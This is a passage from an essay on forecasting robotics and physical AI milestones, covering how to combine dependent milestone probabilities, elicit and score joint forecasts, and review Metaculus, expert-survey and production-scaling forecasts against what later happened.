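A correlation of 0.7 means that the arrival of one milestone should raise a forecaster's estimate for another from 50% to about 75%. Nobody has shown this for physical-world capabilities, and the evidence that they share causes is mixed, so the 0.7 is an assumption. Evidence that milestones which arrive earlier than expected tend to do so together would support it. A forecaster who uses 0.7 should also report the chance of reaching the milestones together under other correlations, such as 0.3 and 0.9, which give 20% and 39%.

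The bell curves are also an assumption, and they matter most when estimating the chance of unexpectedly early arrivals. Suppose each milestone has a 5% chance of arriving by 2028. With the same correlation of 0.7, the Gaussian copula gives about a 1.1% chance that all three arrive by then. But if any of them could arrive that early only through a single breakthrough that delivers all three, the chance is 5%. Modeling the breakthrough directly is therefore a better way to estimate the chance of sudden joint progress.

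Errors in the separate probabilities can distort the joint estimate as much as errors about dependence. If each milestone really has a 40% chance, the chance of all three falls from 31% to 22%, about the same as if the correlation had fallen to 0.4. In the trial with 153 novices, the researchers allowed for dependence between laboratory tasks but were still far too optimistic because they had underestimated how hard some of the tasks were, which a better estimate of the correlation would not have corrected.

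### The date of the last milestone

All three milestones have been reached only once the last one arrives. If each has a median date of 2035, the chance of reaching all three by then is 31%, or 12.5% if they are independent, so the median date for the set must be later than 2035.

The size of the delay depends on how uncertain the dates are. In the table, each date follows a bell curve centred on 2035 with a standard deviation of five years, so it has about a two-thirds chance of falling between 2030 and 2040.

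| Milestones required | All by 2035, if independent | Median delay | All by 2035, correlation 0.7 | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 2.7 years | 37% | 1.5 years |
| 3 | 12.5% | 4.1 years | 31% | 2.3 years |
| 6 | 1.6% | 6.2 years | 22% | 3.5 years |
| 10 | 0.1% | 7.5 years | 17% | 4.2 years |

Doubling the standard deviation would double every delay. Someone can therefore reasonably expect each part of an unstaffed laboratory by 2035 but not the complete laboratory until nearly 2040.

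Correlation has little effect when one milestone lags well behind the others. For three milestones with medians of 2030, 2033 and 2040 and the same spread, the median date for reaching all three is about half a year after 2040 if the dates are independent, and exactly 2040 if they are perfectly correlated. In that case, a forecaster would do better to study the slowest milestone than the correlations.

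The date when the last component is ready is only the earliest that a finished laboratory could exist, since somebody still has to make the parts work together. A forecaster can treat integration as another condition to be met or add some years for it.

### More than one way to get there

So far there has been only one route to an unstaffed laboratory. Engineers might instead build a sealed one, in which liquids move through tubes and no robot ever picks up a vial. Suppose that the first route has a 31% chance of success by 2035 and the sealed laboratory has 20%. The chance that at least one succeeds is

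P(either) = P(first) + P(second) − P(both)

If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 45%. If the sealed laboratory succeeds only in futures where the first route also succeeds, the chance stays at 31%. Positive dependence makes it more likely that all the parts of one route will arrive, but it makes a second route less useful as a backup.

Routes that share parts need more care. Suppose the three milestones are independent at 50% each, and that fixed racks have a 40% chance of making unfamiliar labware unnecessary. The laboratory would still need navigation and fault recovery:

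0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 17.5%

If these two routes were independent, with chances of 12.5% and 10%, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 21%. That is too high, because a failure of fault recovery would stop both.

Forecasters more often make the opposite mistake of overlooking routes, such as a robot inserting a key without force sensors. They then treat force sensors as necessary, and each unnecessary requirement lowers the estimated probability.

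### Asking people about every pair

A forecaster can estimate the dependence between milestones from past cases, if they exist. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) notes that such data are often unavailable or too expensive to collect, and reviews ways of asking experts instead.

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis in 1966. An early version was a game that Kaiser Aluminum gave away as a promotional gift. Players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event on a card happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the chances of other events. The later computer version has six steps:

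1. Choose the events, usually between 10 and 40.
2. Estimate the probability of each by a given year.
3. For every pair, ask what the probability of one event becomes if the other happens.
4. Convert the answers into odds. An event that raises another from 50% to 75% multiplies its odds by three.
5. Have a computer pick an event at random, draw a random number to decide whether it happens, adjust the odds of the others, and continue until it has decided every event.
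6. Repeat this many times and count how often each event, or each combination, occurs.

The answers in step 3 have to be consistent with those in step 2. If one event has a 50% chance and another 60%, the chance of the first given the second must lie between 17% and 83%. Gordon regards finding such conflicts as one of the method's main benefits, because people have to work out which of their judgements was wrong.

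This check doesn't catch every conflict. In one of Gordon's own examples, event 1 has a 25% chance and event 3 has a 75% chance. Event 3 rises to 85% if event 1 happens, while event 1 falls to 15% if event 3 happens. Both answers are within the limits, but the first implies that both events happen in 21% of futures (0.25 × 0.85) and the second implies 11% (0.75 × 0.15). The answers are consistent only as claims about causes, with event 1 making event 3 more likely and event 3 making event 1 less likely. People filling in a matrix may not notice whether they are giving a causal effect or a conditional probability.

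The most serious weakness for conjunctive milestones is that the questions cover only pairs. Suppose that each laboratory milestone has a 50% chance, and a 75% chance if one of the others arrives. The chance of all three could still be anything from 25% to 37.5%. The Gaussian copula selects 31%. The cross-impact steps give 34%, because the simulation triples the third milestone's odds once for each of the first two:

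0.5 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 34%

If both earlier arrivals were signs of the same underlying advance, the simulation has counted that advance twice. The problem is visible in its output, where the 75% the forecaster entered for each pair becomes 78%.

The method is also tedious, because ten events require 90 conditional judgements and forty require 1,560. Gordon warns that people are likely to lose concentration before they finish. He adds that nobody has proved that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than ordinary ones.

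### Conditional questions and trees

A forecaster who cares about only a few links can ask about those directly. The forecasting platform Metaculus does this with conditional pairs, in which people estimate the chance of one event both if another happens and if it doesn't. The example in *Metaculus introduces new conditional pair forecast questions* is whether Alphabet will decline, depending on whether Bing has at least 5% of the search market by March 2024. The outcome can also be a date, as in *Metaculus introduces conditional continuous questions*, where the example is when people will reach Mars, depending on whether SpaceX reaches orbit.

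The forecaster's two answers, one assuming the condition is met and one assuming it isn't, must average to her overall forecast when weighted by the chance of each case. If the condition has a 50% chance, answers of 80% and 40% imply 60% overall. If she separately gave a different overall forecast, she has to revise at least one of her numbers.

The main problem with conditional questions is that people read the answers as causal effects. Suppose fault recovery is much more likely in futures where robots handle labware well. Better handling may help with recovery, or both may depend on the same advance in machine vision. A government that paid for better robot hands would improve recovery only in the first case. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking how a forecast would change under different investments or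 policies, which comes closer to what a government needs to know.

Conditional trees help to decide which questions are worth asking. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, tested them on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, a question that has little to do with robotics. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability of extinction, then named earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability substantially, and said by how much. Question writers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to resolve. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecast of extinction.

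The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. A simple version is the average change in her forecast. Suppose she gives an unstaffed laboratory a 50% chance. An event with a 50% chance that would take her forecast to 75% if it happened and 25% if it didn't would move it by 25 points on average. An event with a 5% chance that would take her forecast to 95% would move it by only 4.5 points on average, because the event usually wouldn't happen and she would then lower her forecast only slightly.

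Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. But the most informative question, about an AI system causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffective, would remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The ranking also relies on eight people, who gave many of their answers in under a minute. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this and that the method takes a lot of labour.

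A bigger limitation for joint forecasting is that the ranking scores each event only by its link to the final outcome. An analyst could learn that handling and fault recovery both help predict unstaffed laboratories and still not know how the two depend on each other. She would also have to ask about combinations of outcomes, and ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible combinations.

Trees also help compare different people's forecasts. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests putting one's own probabilities into another forecaster's structure. If Lee did this with Cotra's forecast of a self-sufficient AI population, it would help show how much of their disagreement is about the parts of the forecast and how much is about the links between them.

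### Modelling the shared cause

An analyst can model why milestones depend on one another instead of estimating directly how strongly they do. She lists the drivers they share, such as the ability of general-purpose models, the supply of robot data or the amount of investment. She then gives each driver a probability and estimates the chance of every milestone with and without it. For any given state of the drivers, she treats the milestones as independent.

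Suppose there is one driver, a general-purpose model that can control robots reliably, with a 50% chance of existing by 2033. Each laboratory milestone has an 85% chance by 2035 if the model exists and 15% if it doesn't, so each still has a 50% chance overall. The chance of all three is

0.5 × 0.85³ + 0.5 × 0.15³ = 31%

This is the same answer as the copula gave with a correlation of 0.7, but the forecaster now has a reason for the correlation and knows to watch for the model. The chance of all three milestones rises to 61% if the model appears and falls to 0.3% if it doesn't. An expert may also find it easier to argue about the 85% than about a correlation.

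However, the answer is just as sensitive to the assumptions. Changing 85% and 15% to 95% and 5% raises the chance of reaching all three milestones to 43%, and changing them to 70% and 30% lowers it to 18.5%, although the separate forecasts remain at 50%. Omitting a driver causes a similar error. If a recession would delay all three milestones whether or not the model existed, they are not independent once the driver is fixed, and the forecast understates their correlation.

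Tom Davidson's model of AI progress includes AI systems speeding up AI research. According to Sarma and colleagues, whether a user of the model expects a gradual transition or rapid gains depends largely on how fast the user assumes automation will happen. They also say that independent researchers haven't systematically reproduced influential forecasting models of this type or tested them with alternative assumptions.

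A simulation of dates can combine all of these elements. In each run, a computer draws a date for every component, with the dates linked by a copula or shared drivers. It takes the latest date within each route, adds time for integration, and takes the earliest date across the routes. After thousands of runs, the share that finish by 2035 is the forecast. If a component might never arrive, some runs must give it no date.

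With the earlier bell curves and a correlation of 0.7, the median date for reaching all three laboratory milestones is 2037. Adding two years for integration moves it to 2039. If a sealed laboratory provides a second, independent route with a median of 2040 and the same five-year spread, the median date for at least one route succeeding returns to 2037. Leaving out both integration and the second route would have given nearly the same date, but only because the two omissions happen to offset each other in this example.

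Simulations mislead mainly by looking more precise than they are. After 10,000 runs, an estimate of 31% varies by chance by about half a percentage point, but changing the assumed correlation from 0 to 0.9 moves it by 27 points. A simulation that draws each milestone's date separately assumes the dates are independent, even if its author never says so. Werner, Hanea and Morales-Napoles (2017), in *Eliciting multivariate uncertainty from experts*, warn that links between uncertain quantities often affect a model's output in unexpected ways.

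### Scoring a joint forecast

A joint forecast of three yes-or-no milestones gives a probability to each of the eight possible combinations. The table compares two forecasters who both give every milestone a 50% chance.

| What happens | Assuming independence | Assuming a correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All three arrive | 12.5% | 31% |
| None arrives | 12.5% | 31% |
| Each of the six mixed outcomes | 12.5% | 6.3% |

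If a judge scored the milestones one at a time, the two forecasters would always tie, so the judge has to score the whole combination to separate them. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the combination that occurred. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) describes this score as easy to extend to joint forecasts. If all three milestones arrive, or none does, the second forecaster scores 0.91 more than the first (the natural logarithm of 31/12.5). If only one or two arrive, she scores 0.68 less.

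A single result is weak evidence about which forecast is better. If all three milestones are reached, that outcome was 2.5 times as likely under the second forecast as under the first, so someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right would now give the second a 71% chance. If the true correlation is 0.7, reaching odds of 20 to 1 against independence would take about ten sets of three milestones on average. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.7 from 0.5 to the same standard would take about 100 sets.

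The sets would also have to be independent tests. Thirty robot milestones that all depend on the same few language models over the same five years are closer to one independent test than to ten. Conditional questions are also harder to score, because only one branch of each pair comes true. If a condition has a 10% chance of being met, the forecast of what follows when it is met can't be checked nine times out of ten.

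Date forecasts are harder to score, because a simulation produces thousands of possible dates instead of a probability for each combination. Forecasters in other fields score such samples directly, but some of the scores they use barely change when a forecast gets the dependence between outcomes wrong. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) reports that the energy score, which measures how far simulated outcomes lie from the real one, changed by only 7% when a forecast treated perfectly correlated outcomes as uncorrelated.

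*Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues, 2023) measured how often common scores detect a known error. Each test used 30 cases and an error just large enough for the logarithmic score to catch it 80% of the time. A popular score that judges each variable separately caught wrong correlations in 8% to 9% of trials, when false alarms alone would give 5%. The energy score caught them in 11% to 27%. When correlations were missing from the forecast, the energy score would have needed hundreds or thousands of cases to match the logarithmic score.

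These tests mostly involved far more than three variables, and the results depend on the problem. On a model fitted to real solar power data, the energy score detected missing correlations every time, while the popular score still detected them only 5% of the time. A manager who ignored the correlations might keep only the plants in one region running and lose output whenever the weather there was bad. In the simulation, ignoring them cut profits by 2.3%. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) describes scores that assess the copula separately from the individual forecasts and are much more sensitive to errors in it.

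No scoring method can make up for a shortage of resolved cases. Metaculus' series based on the extinction study, *Conditional Trees* (2024), has ten questions and an end date in 2100. Questions about smaller milestones would resolve sooner, such as whether scores on three particular robot benchmarks will each pass a threshold within six months. A forecaster could collect dozens of those in a few years, although benchmark scores might move together much more or much less closely than larger milestones such as the arrival of working laboratories.

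## What do current forecasts say, and how have earlier ones fared?

About 1,900 people on Metaculus have predicted when someone will announce the "first general AI system". To qualify, a single system has to meet all four conditions, one of them physical. Metaculus has a companion question about the first "weakly general" system, which doesn't need a robot.

### A milestone with four conditions

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
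|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to unmask the machine |
| Knowledge | Score 90% on a test of ambiguous sentences and reach the 75th percentile in SAT maths | Score at least 75% in every subject of the MMLU exams, and 90% on average |
| Further skill | Explore all 24 rooms of a classic Atari game after less than 100 hours of play | Solve 90% of the APPS programming problems at the first attempt |
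| Physical | None | Assemble a detailed model car |

The weaker conditions come from an early version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. *Forecasting AGI*, an analysis from early 2025, gives the exam and programming conditions for the stronger one. The official physical condition requires the robot to build a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions that a person could read. This is more demanding than assembling a Lego set, which is how Alexander describes the condition in *Through a Glass Darkly*. But one demonstration is enough, so a robot that succeeded once in twenty attempts could qualify.

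Both questions also require a "unified" system. Under the early wording, developers can't just combine a separate program for each test, and the system must be able to explain its own answers. The stronger question therefore tests whether one system can do both intellectual and physical tasks. A language model that passed the exams and assembled the car by direct control would probably count, but people might dispute whether a language model paired with a separate robot foundation model does.

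In late October 2026, Metaculus showed a median date of 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI, with the middle half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029. For general AI, the median was 8 November 2030 and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036. A quarter of the probability for weakly general AI therefore fell on dates that had already passed. A past date can still be correct, because the date that counts is when developers first describe the system in public, even if the judges rule on it later. Some forecasters may think that an existing system already qualifies, and others may not have updated their forecasts.

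The gap of three years and two months between the medians does not measure how far robots lag behind software, because the two questions also differ in their exams, programming test and conversation. In early 2025, *Forecasting AGI* judged robotics and APPS to be the two conditions furthest from being met, and noted that nobody had tested most of the best models on either MMLU or APPS. A capable system could therefore miss the milestone for a while because its developers were not interested in running an old benchmark. Requiring several uncertain conditions to be met together also pushes back the expected date, even when none of them is harder than the rest.

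The forecast's history is another reason for caution. In a February 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), the median for general AI was April 2030. By that October it had moved to June 2033, and a year later it was back in 2030. The outlook for robotics surely didn't worsen by three years between February and October 2025. Anthony (2020) posed the companion question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*. Over the year from October 2025, its median moved only from October 2027 to September 2027. The gap between the two medians shrank by two and a half years, but the medians don't show which condition was responsible.

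Metaculus could estimate how much the robotics requirement affects forecasts by asking the same forecasters the same question without the model car. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute asked a question that included only some of the general-AI conditions. But different people answered it at a different time, so comparing the two sets of forecasts would not isolate the effect of the robotics requirement.

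### Dates for particular robots

Separate questions about robots are more informative, although far fewer people answer them. In April 2026, Epoch AI and Metaculus released a series of questions on the future of robotics. The first three rows below come from *Questions by exmateriae*, as of October 2026. The rest are a year older and come from Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) and the questions listed beside it.

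| Milestone | Median date | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Commercially available robots build IKEA furniture on their own | November 2029 | 32 |
| Commercially available robots build a personal computer | February 2030 | 23 |
| General-purpose robots build a small house | August 2032 | 16 |
| Robots match a kindergartner at building with LEGO | March 2027 | 219 |
| Somebody develops a reliable and general household robot | August 2032 | 53 |
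| The public can buy a robot that safely changes a baby's nappy | July 2041 | 18 |

The forecasters expect robots to go from assembling flat-pack furniture to building a house in less than three years, which would be extremely fast. So few people are answering that one or two new forecasts can move a median by months. On Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, the forecast date was August 2030 in June and had moved six months earlier by October.

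The forecast dates for furniture assembly and computer assembly are three months apart. Forecasters may expect the same advance in robot hands to make both possible, or they may have given two difficult assembly tasks similar dates. Nobody asked them how likely computer assembly would be if furniture assembly came early, so these are separate forecasts.

Manifold, a play-money prediction market, also has a question about a reliable and general household robot. In January 2025, traders on *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* gave it a 67% chance of arriving before 2030. By that December, they gave it 49%. Metaculus forecasters had given it a 25% chance of arriving before late April 2029 and a 50% chance before August 2032, which implies very roughly a 30% chance by the end of 2029. The platforms' different rules for what counts could explain much of the disagreement.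 They nearly agree on IKEA furniture. Manifold's *Robot assembles IKEA furniture using printed instructions, before 2030?* stood at 40% in November 2025, and the later Metaculus median implies about 50%.

Forecasts about price have become more optimistic even as confidence in household robots has fallen. Metaculus forecasts of the chance that a general-purpose robot that learns new tasks from video will be sold for under $20,000 before 2030 rose from 42% in October 2025 (Metaculus, 2024) to 74% in July 2026. These trends are compatible because a cheap robot that can learn a task from a video might still be bad at it.

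In *The jagged frontier gets a body*, the investors Candelon and Asséo (2026) expect robots to handle objects on assembly lines within three years, restock shelves and serve customers within five, and give general help at home within 10 to 15, which would mean between 2036 and 2041. They visited robot makers in Shenzhen and Beijing before writing, but they give no probabilities, and Asséo helps to sell one Chinese company's robots in Europe. Despite this commercial interest, their date for home robots is later than the Metaculus median.

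### Expert panels, and the missing laboratory

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys computer scientists, economists, superforecasters and the public every month. In its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), as summarised by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the median expert expected autonomous vehicles to go from 0.27% of American rideshare trips at the end of 2024 to 20% by the end of 2030. The public expected 12%. To reach 20%, the share would have to double every year for six years. These are forecasts of deployment, which regulators or costs could hold back.

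The same survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. Even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, with occasional human guidance. On average, the experts estimated that 23% of the panel would pick the rapid scenario as the best match in 2030. Wladawsky-Berger reports this figure as the chance the average expert gave that scenario, but the Institute later corrected its own wording. Each scenario combined a level of progress in software with a level of progress in robots, which fixed the dependence between the two before anyone answered. Someone who expected excellent software but clumsy robots had no scenario that fitted.

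In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* from June 2026, the median expert gave 2050 as the date for artificial general intelligence and the median superforecaster gave 2047, assuming it arrives this century. These dates don't help forecast progress in robotics, because the definition covers occupations that are mainly non-physical and could be met without any working household robots.

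None of these forecasts gives a date for an unstaffed laboratory. The closest is a remark by Ginkgo's chief executive that his company's automation resembles Waymo's driverless cars of five years ago. Taken literally, this means laboratories would reach Waymo's current stage in 2031, but he attached no probability or test to the comparison. A forecaster who wants a date would have to derive one from figures for fault recovery and labware handling, which are mostly guesses.

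### Three physical milestones from 2016

The best record of earlier forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 of them when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, and in 2022 she asked a mostly new group of about 740 the same questions. Three of the milestones needed a robot. The dates are medians from Alexander's comparison of the two surveys.

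| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | Mid-2021 | 2027 | Robots fold T-shirts reliably but slowly |
| Beat the best human runners over 5 km | 2026 | 2032 | A robot has beaten the human record over 100 m |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | 2027 | Robots can't yet assemble flat-pack furniture unaided |

The 2016 laundry forecast was clearly too early. The survey required a robot to match the quality and speed of a typical employee in a clothes shop, and robots still fold too slowly to do that. Alexander summarises the standard as folding as well as the best humans, which is stricter than the survey's wording.

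Robots have made much more progress on the race. In August 2026 a two-legged robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at a competition in Beijing, according to Candelon and Asséo. The winning time a year earlier was 21.5 seconds. The robot averaged almost 42 km/h, while the best human runners cover 5 km at roughly 23 km/h, so speed is no longer the obstacle. A sprint still doesn't meet the criterion, which specifies a 5 km race through city streets. The course would have corners, and Tiangong Ultra couldn't stop at the end of a straight track without hitting a padded barrier. Even so, the 2016 panel's date looks about right, and the 2022 panel's looks several years too late.

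Assembly is the clearest example of how a demonstration can fall short of a criterion. In 2018 a robot in Singapore assembled an IKEA chair in 20 minutes and 19 seconds (Fortune, 2018). It used ordinary parts, including two arms, a 3D camera and force detectors, and the researchers had first given it instructions describing how the pieces fit together. Ross Knepper, who had also worked on furniture-building robots, told Scientific American that the dream was one system that could assemble the entire IKEA catalogue, "but we're not there yet." Eight years later, Rivière and Denain still put furniture assembly in their lowest class. Assembling one chair was far from being able to assemble the whole catalogue, and the criterion "any LEGO set" also covers a whole range of products.

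In the six years between the two surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone slipped by three years. Alexander suggests that experts partly choose a number of years that sounds right for an easy or hard problem, regardless of the current year. If they had repeated the same number of years in both surveys, each date would have slipped by six years. The date for the race did slip by six years and the date for laundry by five and a half, but the date for LEGO slipped by only one.

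Forecasts for software milestones, by contrast, were too late. By the time Alexander wrote, AI had reached nine of the 32 milestones before the median dates forecast in 2022. None of the nine needed a robot, and AI had already reached some of them when the experts answered.

### Self-driving cars and Rodney Brooks

Self-driving cars are the usual example of premature forecasting. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. None was carrying passengers without a driver in 2020. He later gave similarly early dates for Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters noted his plan to use the robots inside Tesla by 2025 and mass-produce them for other companies in 2026. By October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Tesla an 18% chance of mass-producing humanoids by the end of 2027.

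Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, set out to correct this optimism. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel, and he has graded it every January since. Many take the form "no earlier than" a given date, so they are proved wrong if the event happens sooner. He predicted that dexterous robot hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030, and nothing so far contradicts him.

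Brooks was too sceptical in one case. He predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, so the prediction as worded was wrong by about eight years. Brooks has long stressed how much these cars depend on remote human help, and a stricter criterion that excluded such help might still be unmet.

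The best-known failed forecasts in this field relied partly on predictions from people who were selling cars. But a forecaster who concluded from the missed predictions for 2020 that all later ones would fail too would not have foreseen Waymo's driverless taxi service.

### Ninety per cent by the end of 2026

Early in 2026, Rintamaki wrote in *The One Nine Thesis* that by the end of the year robotic manipulation "could be" as fast as a human's, with at least 90% general-purpose reliability in the real world. He based this on the many untried ways to improve robots. For example, the robot maker 1X had trained a model on 900 hours of first-person video and 70 hours of remotely controlled robot operation, and he thought developers could expand some of these data sources more than a hundredfold within the year.

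Robots have come close to meeting each of the claim's three conditions separately. Amazon's warehouse robot is fast and reliable enough, but only in a setting built for it. In April, Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) reported that the company Generalist had announced "production-level success rates" on a broad range of skills. Those rates are the company's own, for skills it selected, and don't show 90% success on whatever task a customer brings. GPT-6 Astra handles unfamiliar instructions far better than robot models do, but it is slow and still fails most of its RoboDojo attempts.

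The best real-world result on RoboDojo in July was 12.8%, far below 90% at human speed, even allowing for how hard the tasks are. With a few weeks of 2026 left, the claim looks almost certain to fail.

Rintamaki admitted that the evaluations available to measure such a claim were primitive, and he never specified which tasks would count. A supporter could therefore point to Generalist in December and a critic to RoboDojo, and his wording would allow both. He also wrote "could be" without giving a probability. A forecast such as "a 20% chance of 90% success on a random sample of 50 household tasks" would have been easier to learn from.

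### How fast could factories build the robots?

Capable robots will contribute little to the economy until factories have made many of them. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) therefore forecast production separately from capability. They assume a leap in capability that creates almost unlimited demand, then estimate how quickly output could grow. Their scenario also assumes plentiful capital and factories run by ordinary human managers and workers.

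| Type | Made in 2025 | Current doubling time | Doubling time after a demand shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | Estimated separately |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 5 to 8 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years | 10 to 16 months |
| Drones | 16 million | About 2.7 years | 10 to 16 months |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | 10 to 16 months |

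The last column is based on wartime production. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it, so the annual growth factor was 2.2 times as large in wartime. For Soviet tanks, the ratio was about 1.4. The number of four-legged robots now grows about 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 or 2.2 gives annual growth of 3.2-fold or 5.1-fold, which means doubling every seven or five months.

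Denain and Rivière based this range on the cases they consider most comparable, and two of their other cases fall well outside it. American synthetic rubber production went from hardly growing to growing 4.65-fold a year. World production of the small camera-guided drones used in Ukraine, the one case in their table that involves robots, sped up by a factor of only 1.2, from 1.11-fold to 1.32-fold a year. If production of other drones sped up by the same factor, it would double about every 20 months.

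Humanoid production is harder to forecast because so few humanoids are made now. Denain and Rivière think the current growth is probably anomalous, since most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. They assume that growth slows to a doubling every nine months by the end of 2027, when output reaches about 200,000 a year and the shock occurs. If production then grew at wartime rates, it would reach 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

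Their estimate based on production constraints is lower. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by then and 5 to 10 million plausible, while anything above 15 million would need unusual luck. One constraint is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into enough force to move a limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and today's entire supply would cover about 500,000 humanoids a year. The other constraint is factory space. New plants take six to nine months to build in China when everyone hurries, and over two years in most Western countries.

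Making ten million humanoids a year would take roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. That estimate assumes that RoboFab, an American plant, will reach 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year. It currently makes between 150 and 500, probably because few customers want more. The estimate is also uncertain because a humanoid with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers, so production of the robots most able to do human work might also be the slowest to scale up.

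These numbers all depend on the shock arriving at the end of 2027. The Metaculus median for a robot that can build flat-pack furniture is almost two years later, and Candelon and Asséo allow until late 2029 for handling on assembly lines. If capability arrives then, most of the figures for 2030 would move to 2032 or later. In October 2025, the median forecast on a Metaculus (2024) question about humanoid sales, which closes at the end of 2029, was 3.47 million units. Output that kept doubling every six months would reach about 4 million a year in 2029, so the forecasters seem to expect something close to the trend that Denain and Rivière distrust.

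### The industrial explosion

Forethought considers what would happen if robots built the factories that build robots, and expects three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, perhaps raising physical output tenfold, because people would move into manual jobs and the average worker and firm would come closer to the best. Robots then replace the workers. Eventually, very small machines take over the work because they can copy themselves faster.

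At the start of the second stage, the number of robots doubles about once a year, whereas the most recent doubling took six years. Forethought estimates the one-year doubling time in two ways. One is to divide the value that American manufacturers add each year by the value of their buildings and machines. The ratio is about a half, so the equipment could reproduce its own value in two years, and better management by AI would shorten that to a year or less.

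The other calculation starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and can do everything a $40,000-a-year worker does. Because the robot works day and night, and as well as the most productive people, its work is worth $240,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Forethought then adds the cost of building new factories instead of renting old ones, and the extra cost of building them quickly, which lengthens the time to one or two years. Removing the cost of human planning shortens it to about a year.

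Growth would then speed up, because robots get cheaper to make as more are produced. Forethought estimates that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If it takes three, the first three doublings last three years, the next three 18 months, and the next three nine months. The doubling time would approach zero after six years if nothing intervened. This would take two years if the growth rate doubled with every doubling of the population, and ten years if it doubled with every five. Forethought thinks physical limits would stop the acceleration at doubling times of days or weeks, by analogy with how fast fruit flies and rats multiply.

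The most serious objection is that the payback calculation starts with robots that can already do every physical task as well as a person, a far harder conjunctive milestone than a model car. If robots could do only 95% of the tasks, people would have to do the rest, and the supply of people doesn't double every year. Lee's doubts about wear and repair also apply, since a robot that spends much of its life under repair takes longer to pay for itself.

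The value-added calculation is also too narrow. Manufacturers buy electricity and raw materials from power companies and mines, which generally need more equipment for each dollar of output. A fully self-reproducing economy would have to reproduce their equipment too, so its doubling time should be longer than the manufacturing figure suggests. Forethought also estimated the feedback from cheaper robots using learning rates from chemicals, energy and other industries, because it found no trustworthy data on robots.

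Forethought calls its work a rough research note and concedes several of these points, which don't rule out a slower version of its claim. Even a doubling every three years would be twice as fast as the last doubling, and would matter a great deal if it continued. But the one-year figure estimates how fast a complete robot economy could grow, and is almost no help in forecasting when one will exist. It also differs from Denain and Rivière's doubling times, which are for new products that draw on an existing economy run by people.

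### Did the errors run in one direction?

Forecasters have predicted some physical capabilities too early, but not all of them, so they can't correct their forecasts just by pushing every date back and treating a delay in one capability as a warning about all the others.

| Area | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling | Robots fold laundry by mid-2021 | Still too slow in 2026 | Too early |
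| Handling | Inserting a key requires force sensors | Cameras were enough | Too pessimistic |
| Legged movement | A robot wins the 5 km race in 2032 | Faster than any human over 100 m in 2026 | Probably too late |
| Driving | A million robotaxis in 2020 | None without drivers | Too early |
| Driving | No citywide driverless taxis before 2032 | San Francisco, 2024 | Too late |
| Laboratory work | 13% to 19% of unaided novices complete three core tasks | 6.6% did | Too optimistic |
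| Investment | Funding for humanoids falls away | It doubled to about $3 billion in 2025 | Too low |

The last row comes from *Why we were wrong about humanoids*, in which the annual State of AI report reviews its own forecast. It argues that the forecast's doubts about the product were justified, but that it underestimated how much money investors would put in anyway. Investment and capability can evidently change independently for years.

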